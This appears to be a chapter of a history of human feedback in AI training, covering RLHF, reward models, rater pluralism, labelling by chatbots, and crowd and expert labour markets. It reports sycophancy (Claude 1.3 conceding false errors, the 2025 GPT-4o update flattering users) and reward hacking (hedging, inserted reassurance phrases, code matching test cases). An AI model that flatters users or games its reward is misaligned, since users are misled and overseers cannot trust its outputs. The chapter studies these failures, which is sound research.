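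The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or skips the pair. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer. The robot practises with those scores as its reward, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour. From 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another and land upright.

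People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores, just as they find it easier to pick an odd one out than to rate similarity. They also had to keep comparing as the program improved. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever.

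To turn choices into scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. If the reward model gives A the score rA and B the score rB, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1 gives 0.73. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training uses the usual loss, so P settles at the share of people who choose A, as with soft labels. If 60% choose A, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

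### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the human-data supplier Scale AI. Unlike ImageNet's workers, who answered simple questions, these contractors had to pass a screening test, follow detailed instructions and judge texts ranging from summaries to poems. They could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

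In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which are the requests that users type, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained between 6 pairwise comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine), which the researchers used to train a reward model with 6 billion weights.

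The third step used another 31,000 prompts and no further human answers. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. To stop the model from drifting too far, the researchers subtracted a penalty of c × log(p_new/p_old) from the score, where c is a constant and p_old and p_new are the answer's probabilities before and during this step. If an answer has become 20 times as probable, the logarithm is 3.0, so with c = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points.

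The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so it had not just learned the preferences of the contractors who trained it. When a task required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training step for the largest model used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pre-training.

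Two contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted the choices of the contractors whose choices it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy. Despite the similar figures, the model may have had more to learn, because the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the highest possible accuracy. If 84% of contractors preferred the same answer in each comparison, two of them would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a model that always picked the majority's answer would be right 84% of the time. If instead all contractors agreed on 45% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, two of them would agree about as often, but no model could be right more than about 73% of the time.

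When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general as a shortcut.

### What a single score leaves out

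A reward gap of 0.41 between answers A and B can describe two different groups. Everybody in the group may find the answers about equally good and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always want A while the other 40% always want B. A chatbot that gives answer A does little harm in the first group, but in the second it gives 40% of people the wrong answer every time, and it would do better to ask users what they want. The reward model can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can most datasets. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases, so their data usually didn't show whether others would have disagreed. Losing this information does more harm than it does when a majority vote settles disputed labels, because the chatbot is then trained to maximize the merged score.

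The score also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to each person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the wealthy users, who make up 80% of the total, value other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while the poorer 20% value them at 1 and 10. The grant information is then worth 2 on average and the other content 1. But the comparisons record only that 80% of users chose the other content, so its score is 1.39 higher.

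With more than two answers, the reward model can fail to score the majority's favorite highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that uses the average probability of an answer beating each of the others. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and another 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people prefer A. If C were not in the dataset, A would score highest. Raters who know how the system works may also have a reason to lie. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would score highest.

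### Too much optimisation

Even if everyone agreed, the reward model would only approximate their judgement, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well, including those the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the size of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's reward model as a stand-in and called its scores the gold scores. They used this model to make 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and checked the gold scores of its answers.

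The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's own score kept rising. One way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the distance from the original language model. More exactly, d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed, and here it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the best of 10 answers has a gold score of 0.83. The peak is 1.0, at about 150 answers. The score then falls to 0.95 for 1,000 answers and 0.66 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning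 the curve was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

Random errors in the reward model explain only part of this. If its score were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both were normally distributed, each extra point of reward-model score would raise the gold score by half a point on average, and the gold score would never fall. A falling gold score therefore suggests that optimisation also finds kinds of answers that the reward model systematically misjudges.

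Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size, so a developer can't use the curves to work out how many comparisons to buy. Penalizing the model for drifting from the original had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

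Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as answer length. Both studies used a model in place of human judges, so they are good evidence for the shape of the curve but not for the point at which real users would notice a decline.

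### Agreeing with the user

People may also prefer wrong answers, and an accurate reward model will then reproduce their mistake. The most closely studied case is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with or flatters users when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All of them praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

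Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters encourage this by examining 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model predicted the workers' choices from the results. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and workers also favoured truthful answers.

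In a second test, the team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human comparisons, scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the team had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts and did not let workers look anything up. Raters face a similar situation when they judge a fluent answer on an unfamiliar subject.

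However, users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The model and human judges gave the same verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate about 92% of the time. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, Meta's Community Alignment dataset, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

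| Dataset | Chose the more agreeable answer | Equally agreeable | Chose the less agreeable answer | Gap | Gap when the user made an unsound moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery, but the Chatbot Arena figure for unsound claims is large. Even a weak preference can matter, because optimisation increases whatever raises the score, and agreeing is easy. Some of the same Meta researchers built Community Alignment, the dataset that does best in the study, so an independent check would be useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also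 found a cause of inappropriate agreement outside preference data. Across 14 models, such agreement rose by 7 percentage points when a matching profile of the user was added just before the question.

User feedback contributed to a failure at OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no measurements separating the effect of the ratings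 from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, but they may think less of its advice a week later.

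### Whose idea of a good answer

Ouyang and colleagues disclosed whose preferences InstructGPT had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors followed the researchers' instructions, which prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

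Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected preferences from a far more varied group. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. Each person filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held up to six conversations, some about their values or about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a sliding scale. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and links every rating to the rater's profile.

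The models' ranking depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the researchers found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings. Differences also remained when people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

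Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US sample tended to get a model it liked less than when 100 representative Americans chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole sample went up, but people who weren't white were worse off. No single choice could have satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among four, compared with 25% for a random pick. The participants all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

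Recruiting more varied people doesn't help much if they all choose among similar answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't express that preference if every candidate answer is secular. The team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers. The researchers had selected two of these to represent opposite values and a third to balance them. Choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security.

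Zhang and colleagues calculate that the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, meaning that 41% of people had average choices within the models' range. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers, since the average participant was close to the balanced position and many people outside the range may have been only slightly outside it. The effect on datasets is clearer. When a model wrote four answers independently, as developers usually have it do, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time.

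### Proposed remedies

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and models trained on people's choices among such answers learned varied preferences much better. The method also worked better than collecting independent answers from all 21 models. The team used it to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can tell whether people are unsure which answer is better or firmly disagree about it.

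*PLURAL* (2026) turns answers from an international survey of values into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 countries, to avoid having to collect comparisons from people. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on this data represented their national values better. This result is encouraging, but the survey's respondents never saw the chatbot answers they were assumed to prefer, and a national average can hide as much disagreement as a global one.

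Other remedies change what the reward model learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they used HH-RLHF, which combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the range was wide for answers on which the two goals conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists many related methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group that is worst served. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, the other 40% value them the other way round, and everyone values a compromise at 0.5. Maximising the average would favour A, which scores 0.6, but MaxMin-RLHF would favour the compromise, because A is worth 0 to the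 worst-served group and the compromise is worth 0.5.

To reduce sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often a dataset rewards agreement with unsound claims and rebalancing it before training. Sharma and colleagues found that adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation made Claude 2's reward model favour less sycophantic answers. After withdrawing its GPT‑4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models that behave badly even if users like them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

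### What OpenAI and Meta disclosed

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that the signals it used to train ChatGPT covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's published rules for its models, and whether users liked them. The account does not give the number of raters, their countries or the weight of each signal. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT was much more specific about the people and the data.

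Meta released the Community Alignment comparisons, 44% of them with the annotators' written reasons, so outsiders can check who took part and what they chose. In 2026, Meta's researchers published an analysis of how far this and two other public datasets reward agreement. A public research dataset does not show which comparisons a company used to train its products, though, and people who use a chatbot generally can't find out whose preferences shaped its answers.

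## Machine labellers, paid experts and the end of Mechanical Turk, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, chatbots trained partly on crowd workers' judgements could do much of the work those workers were paid to do. A language model can classify a comment as political or not in a second or two, for a fraction of a cent. Researchers began giving labelling tasks to models instead of people, and some of the workers they still hired used models to do the tasks.

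### Chatbots as labellers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared Mechanical Turk workers with GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 6,183 tweets and news articles, many of them about how social media sites remove or flag posts. The questions included whether a text was relevant to the subject, which of six topics it covered, and which of fourteen ways of framing a political issue it used. Trained politics students supplied the reference answers. The workers and GPT-3.5 received the same written instructions as the students, without worked examples.

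On average, the model matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the workers did. Each of its labels cost about 0.3 cents, a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label. But it was not reliable on every collection of texts. When it judged relevance, which has only two possible answers, its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across the collections.

Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts where two students had given the same answer, which left out some difficult cases. The students agreed 79% of the time on average. The researchers also scored each worker's label separately, although requesters usually combine several. Combining labels from five workers might have given much better results than using one, but at those prices the five would have cost about 150 times as much as one label from the model.

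The model was also more consistent. Two of its answers to the same question agreed 91% of the time, or 97% on a less random setting, compared with 56% for two workers. But asking the same model again is a poor way to check its first answer, because the second will usually repeat the first one's mistakes.

Other comparisons were less favourable to the models. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one of three tasks and matched them on the other two. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* that ChatGPT's performance varied considerably across simple yes-or-no questions about news tweets, and that a much smaller model trained on human labels for the task generally did better. *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing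 and LLM* (2024) found that adding a good model's labels to the crowd's gave better results than using the model alone, as one would expect if models and people make different mistakes.

These studies used models that are now several generations old, so their figures probably understate how accurate a 2026 model would be. Even with stronger models, people still have to define the categories. Gilardi and colleagues' students used categories that researchers had devised for their own study, and nobody could have measured ChatGPT's accuracy without the students' labels. A dataset labelled by one model also records that model's boundary for a category such as "toxic", and doesn't show how people would have disagreed about it.

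### Workers who used chatbots

Researchers could no longer be sure that crowd workers wrote their own answers. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that workers had used language models for 33% to 46% of the summaries in a small study on Mechanical Turk. The task was to condense the abstract of a medical research paper to about 100 words for $1. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the team removed duplicates.

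To detect machine-written text, the team fine-tuned a small language model on human summaries from an earlier study and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT. The model distinguished the two kinds with 99% accuracy on test summaries. The team then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 46 new summaries was synthetic. The range of 33% to 46% comes from applying two cut-offs to these estimates. Fifteen summaries had a probability above 98%, and 21 had a probability above 50%. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 20% to 45% for the lower figure and 31% to 61% for the higher.

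The web page also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human. Of 13 summaries that involved pasting but shared little text with the abstract, it classified ten as synthetic, even with the stricter cut-off. This supports the estimate for that task, but the researchers chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Workers have much less to gain from using a chatbot when they only have to click on photographs of cats.

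Press accounts often left out these limits. When Mechanical Turk closed, The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI for their tasks. The study measured one writing task in June 2023, so it cannot support a figure for the whole workforce or for any later year.

In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries were synthetic. They then tested ways to prevent this on another 720 workers. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6%. Asking workers not to use language models and showing the abstract as an image, which prevents copying, reduced it to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable,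 since only 11 of the 31 whose timing or pasted text showed they had used a model admitted it.

The synthetic summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, and were much more alike. They might suit a requester who only needs good summaries. But the task came from an earlier study of what information people lose when they summarise, and a chatbot's summaries can't show that.

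### Feedback from a model

Chatbot developers also used language models in place of some of the people whose comparisons of answers trained their reward models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a language model judge which answers were less harmful, using a "constitution" of 16 short principles. One was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

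Training began with a chatbot that had learned only to be helpful. The researchers gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as asking for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complied. They then asked it to criticise its answer using one of the principles and to rewrite the answer based on that criticism. After repeating this up to four times per request, they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

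Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request. Another language model received a multiple-choice question containing a principle and both answers, and its probabilities for the two options became a soft label. For example, if it gave 0.45 to the first answer and 0.15 to the second, the label would be 75% for the first and 25% for the second. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than recording only the preferred answer. They collected 182,831 comparisons about harm this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one reward model.

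The method replaced the crowd's judgement of which answer was less harmful, but people still judged helpfulness, wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests and tested the finished chatbots. The researchers wrote the principles and said they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way. A reader can inspect 16 principles but not tens of thousands of individual choices, though far fewer people had a say in the principles.

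In the final tests, crowd workers judged the new chatbot less harmful than one that had learned about harm from human comparisons. Part of its advantage came from a change of instructions. The workers who supplied the older comparisons had been looking for the less harmful answer, so they often rewarded refusals to discuss a subject. The workers in the final tests were told to prefer answers that explained the objection, as the new chatbot had learned to do. With too much training, the new chatbot began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests, another case of a model exploiting its reward model.

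Anthropic also changed its supplier of human judgements for that study. The older comparisons came mainly from Upwork and Mechanical Turk, and the final tests from Surge AI, a company that specialises in collecting such judgements.

### Answers a program can check

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check the result. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the program compares the model's final number with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training with such rewards had raised the accuracy of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition.

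In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the average. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and these must get harder as models improve.

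The program replaces the person who would have compared the answers, but somebody usually still has to write the problem, the reference answer or the tests. The reward covers only what the program checks. A model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, or write code that recognises the test cases without solving the general problem. There is no such test for legal advice or a letter of condolence.

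### What experts make

Crowd workers without special training can rarely write a problem that a strong model can't solve, or tell whether the model's answer to a legal question is right. Developers therefore pay lawyers, doctors, physicists and programmers to write difficult problems and their answers. For questions without a single right answer, the experts write rubrics, which list what a good answer should or should not contain.

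Suppose a doctor writes a question from someone whose father takes warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting, and wants ibuprofen for his back. The doctor first drafts one rubric item as "The answer is careful about bleeding". A colleague tries it on a sample answer that mentions bleeding in a long list of side effects, and the two disagree about whether it passes. The doctor rewrites the item as "The answer advises against ibuprofen because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" and gives it 5 points. Two other items are worth 3 points for suggesting that he ask a doctor or pharmacist about paracetamol and 2 points for describing signs of bleeding that need urgent care.

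During training, the chatbot writes four answers, and a second language model checks each answer against each item. The first answer meets the 5-point and 3-point items, so it earns 8 of 10 points, a reward of 0.8. The second fails the 5-point item because it says ibuprofen is fine for a few days, but it meets the other two items and gets 0.5. The third gets 0.3 and the fourth gets 0. Training makes the second answer more probable because its reward is above the average of 0.4, even though the answer could injure the patient.

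The doctor can prevent this by adding an item that subtracts 5 points if an answer says the combination is safe. The second answer then gets 0, the average falls to 0.275, and training makes that answer less probable. Choosing the items and their points requires medical judgement, and the language model only applies them. In 2025, OpenAI published a medical test of this kind, HealthBench, with 48,562 rubric items that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 conversations.

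Rubrics resemble the definitions of the classical theory of concepts, but a doctor can list the conditions for a good answer to one question about warfarin much more easily than for good answers in general, because the doctor doesn't have to foresee every other case. An answer can still satisfy every item and be confusing or wrong about something the doctor didn't think to mention.

Experts also help build simulated workplaces for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software. An agent might receive a copy of an accounting program with an invented company's records and have to cancel a duplicate invoice. A program can then check that the right invoice was cancelled and nothing else changed. Someone who knows the job has to decide what the agent should be able to see, which tasks are realistic and what counts as finishing them. Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence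 for the entire economy* that Deeptune, a start-up his company Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose.

Models now do part of the experts' work too. At Snorkel AI, another supplier, experts design the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, and models do much of the quality checking, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

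### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk had little part in this newer trade. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). Existing customers could continue, but Amazon would add no new features. In late August a banner on the website announced that the whole service would close on 30 September. Krystal Kauffman, a former Mechanical Turk worker and an organiser, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that only a fraction of users saw the banner and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another. An email from Amazon followed on 27 August.

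Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that the marketplace closed permanently on that date. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which Amazon would approve the rest automatically. Customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labelling service, could also no longer send tasks to Mechanical Turk's workers.

Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond "an assessment", so every other explanation is an interpretation. The Next Web suggests that computers had become able to do the tasks that people find easy. It also quotes Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, who told CNBC that Amazon had for years put fewer resources into improving the platform while workers moved to competitors. The Decoder points to AI companies' preference for suppliers with vetted experts. All three may be right, but machine labelling alone is unlikely to explain the closure, because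 several companies that sell human judgement were growing fast at the time. Amazon has not disclosed how many people still used the marketplace. The often-quoted figure of 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's product documentation and is not a recent count.

### The firms that sell expert data

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Surge AI, a competitor, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to press reports citing unnamed sources. In September 2026 Snorkel raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion. It told Reuters that its annualised revenue had grown from about $20 million to more than $350 million in twelve months.

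Mercor began as a hiring platform and now recruits professionals to train and test models. On 10 November 2026 it announced a $750 million investment at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation (CNA, 2026). Its chief executive, Foody, claims it has a network of more than five million experts.

Mercor's revenue is less certain. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, gives an unaudited $614 million for the first half of 2026, based on a financial document. It also describes this as 70% more than a year earlier and more than the whole of 2025. Both comparisons can be true only if revenue fell by at least 30% from the first half of 2025 to the second. That is hard to reconcile with the company's reported growth, so at least one is probably wrong.

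According to the same summary, about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. For the first half of 2026, that would be about $410 million, or $82 each if divided equally among the five million people in its network. Most of them therefore had little or no paid work, and a much smaller number may have earned nearly all the money.

### Pay and conditions

Mechanical Turk's workers had faced a similar gap between posted pay and earnings. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser extension to record when 2,676 workers accepted and submitted 3.8 million tasks, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The workers chose to install the extension, so they may not have been typical, but the records are better evidence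 than people's own estimates of their pay.

Few requesters set out to pay $2 an hour. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but those who paid less posted far more work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for tasks, starting tasks they had to give up, and doing work that requesters rejected. Suppose a task takes one minute and pays 10 cents, or $6 an hour. If a worker spends half a minute finding each task and a requester rejects one in five, five tasks take seven and a half minutes and bring in 40 cents, or $3.20 an hour.

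Kauffman relied on Mechanical Turk full time because an illness forced her to work from home in 2015, when few employers offered remote work. She writes that Amazon and its supporters argued that the platform was never meant to be a full-time job. Pawloski said the work provided meaningful income with flexible hours. Organisers also complained that faulty software suspended workers' accounts and that requesters rejected finished work in bulk.

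Outsourcing companies handled some of the most distressing work. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled text describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture, so that OpenAI could train a program to detect such material. Their employer, Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers described lasting distress and inadequate counselling. Sama replied that counselling was available and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

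Experts can be offered far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relaying a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer. These are only offers, and experts' income also depends on how many paid hours they get.

A communications specialist who spoke to the Turkish news site Bianet had been working 20 hours a week for one of these companies. The client then cut the time it allowed for each task, and she received no pay for tasks that took longer. The number of workers on the project also tripled. In her last two weeks she found three hours of paid work and spent the rest of the time waiting without pay. Another specialist worked for two years on a project for the Russian company Yandex, with helpful managers, until all 30 team members learned by email that the project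 was over. Two interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

Lawsuits raise similar complaints. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about unpaid waiting time, intrusive monitoring, disturbing content and misclassifying workers as contractors. Surge AI faces claims of unpaid wages, and Mercor faces suits over a security breach that exposed workers' recorded interviews and screenshots. The claims against Surge AI and Mercor are allegations, and Scale AI's settlement does not establish that the claims against it were true.

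The companies describe the work more favourably. Foody calls it a new category of work in which experts earn money from what they know. Alex Ratner, Snorkel's chief executive, told Reuters that selling finished data instead of hours of labour lets his company pay experts more. The evidence so far on how much experts actually earn comes mainly from advertisements, interviews and legal claims. Independent records like those Hara and colleagues collected would help to settle the question.

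### Whether human data still drives progress

AI companies pay hundreds of dollars an hour for data, presumably because they expect it to improve their models. Their spending doesn't show how much it actually helps, and developers do not usually publish how much a particular purchase improves a model. Ratner expects all valuable training data to involve some human input for the foreseeable future, and also to require automated methods. He sells a combination of the two, so his view isn't independent evidence.

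Published studies suggest that models can replace a large share of routine human data. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) trained two models to summarise text, one using comparisons made by people and the other using comparisons made by a model. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time. They had no clear preference between the two.

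In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human training examples with synthetic ones in eight question-answering and fact-checking datasets. Replacing up to 90% made little difference to performance, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. Adding as few as 125 human examples reliably improved a model trained only on synthetic ones. If this also holds for harder tasks, developers would still need some human data, but much less than before. Neither study tested expert rubrics or simulated workplaces, so evidence for the value of the most expensive data still comes largely from buyers' private tests.

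The trade also depends on very few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 reportedly came from companies that develop large AI models. Demand could fall quickly if a handful of them learned to make this data themselves, or found that simulated workplaces needed fewer experts. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the security breach and had not resumed it by July. Mercor has told investors that it expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to banks and other businesses.

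## Whether language models have human concepts, 2023 to 2026

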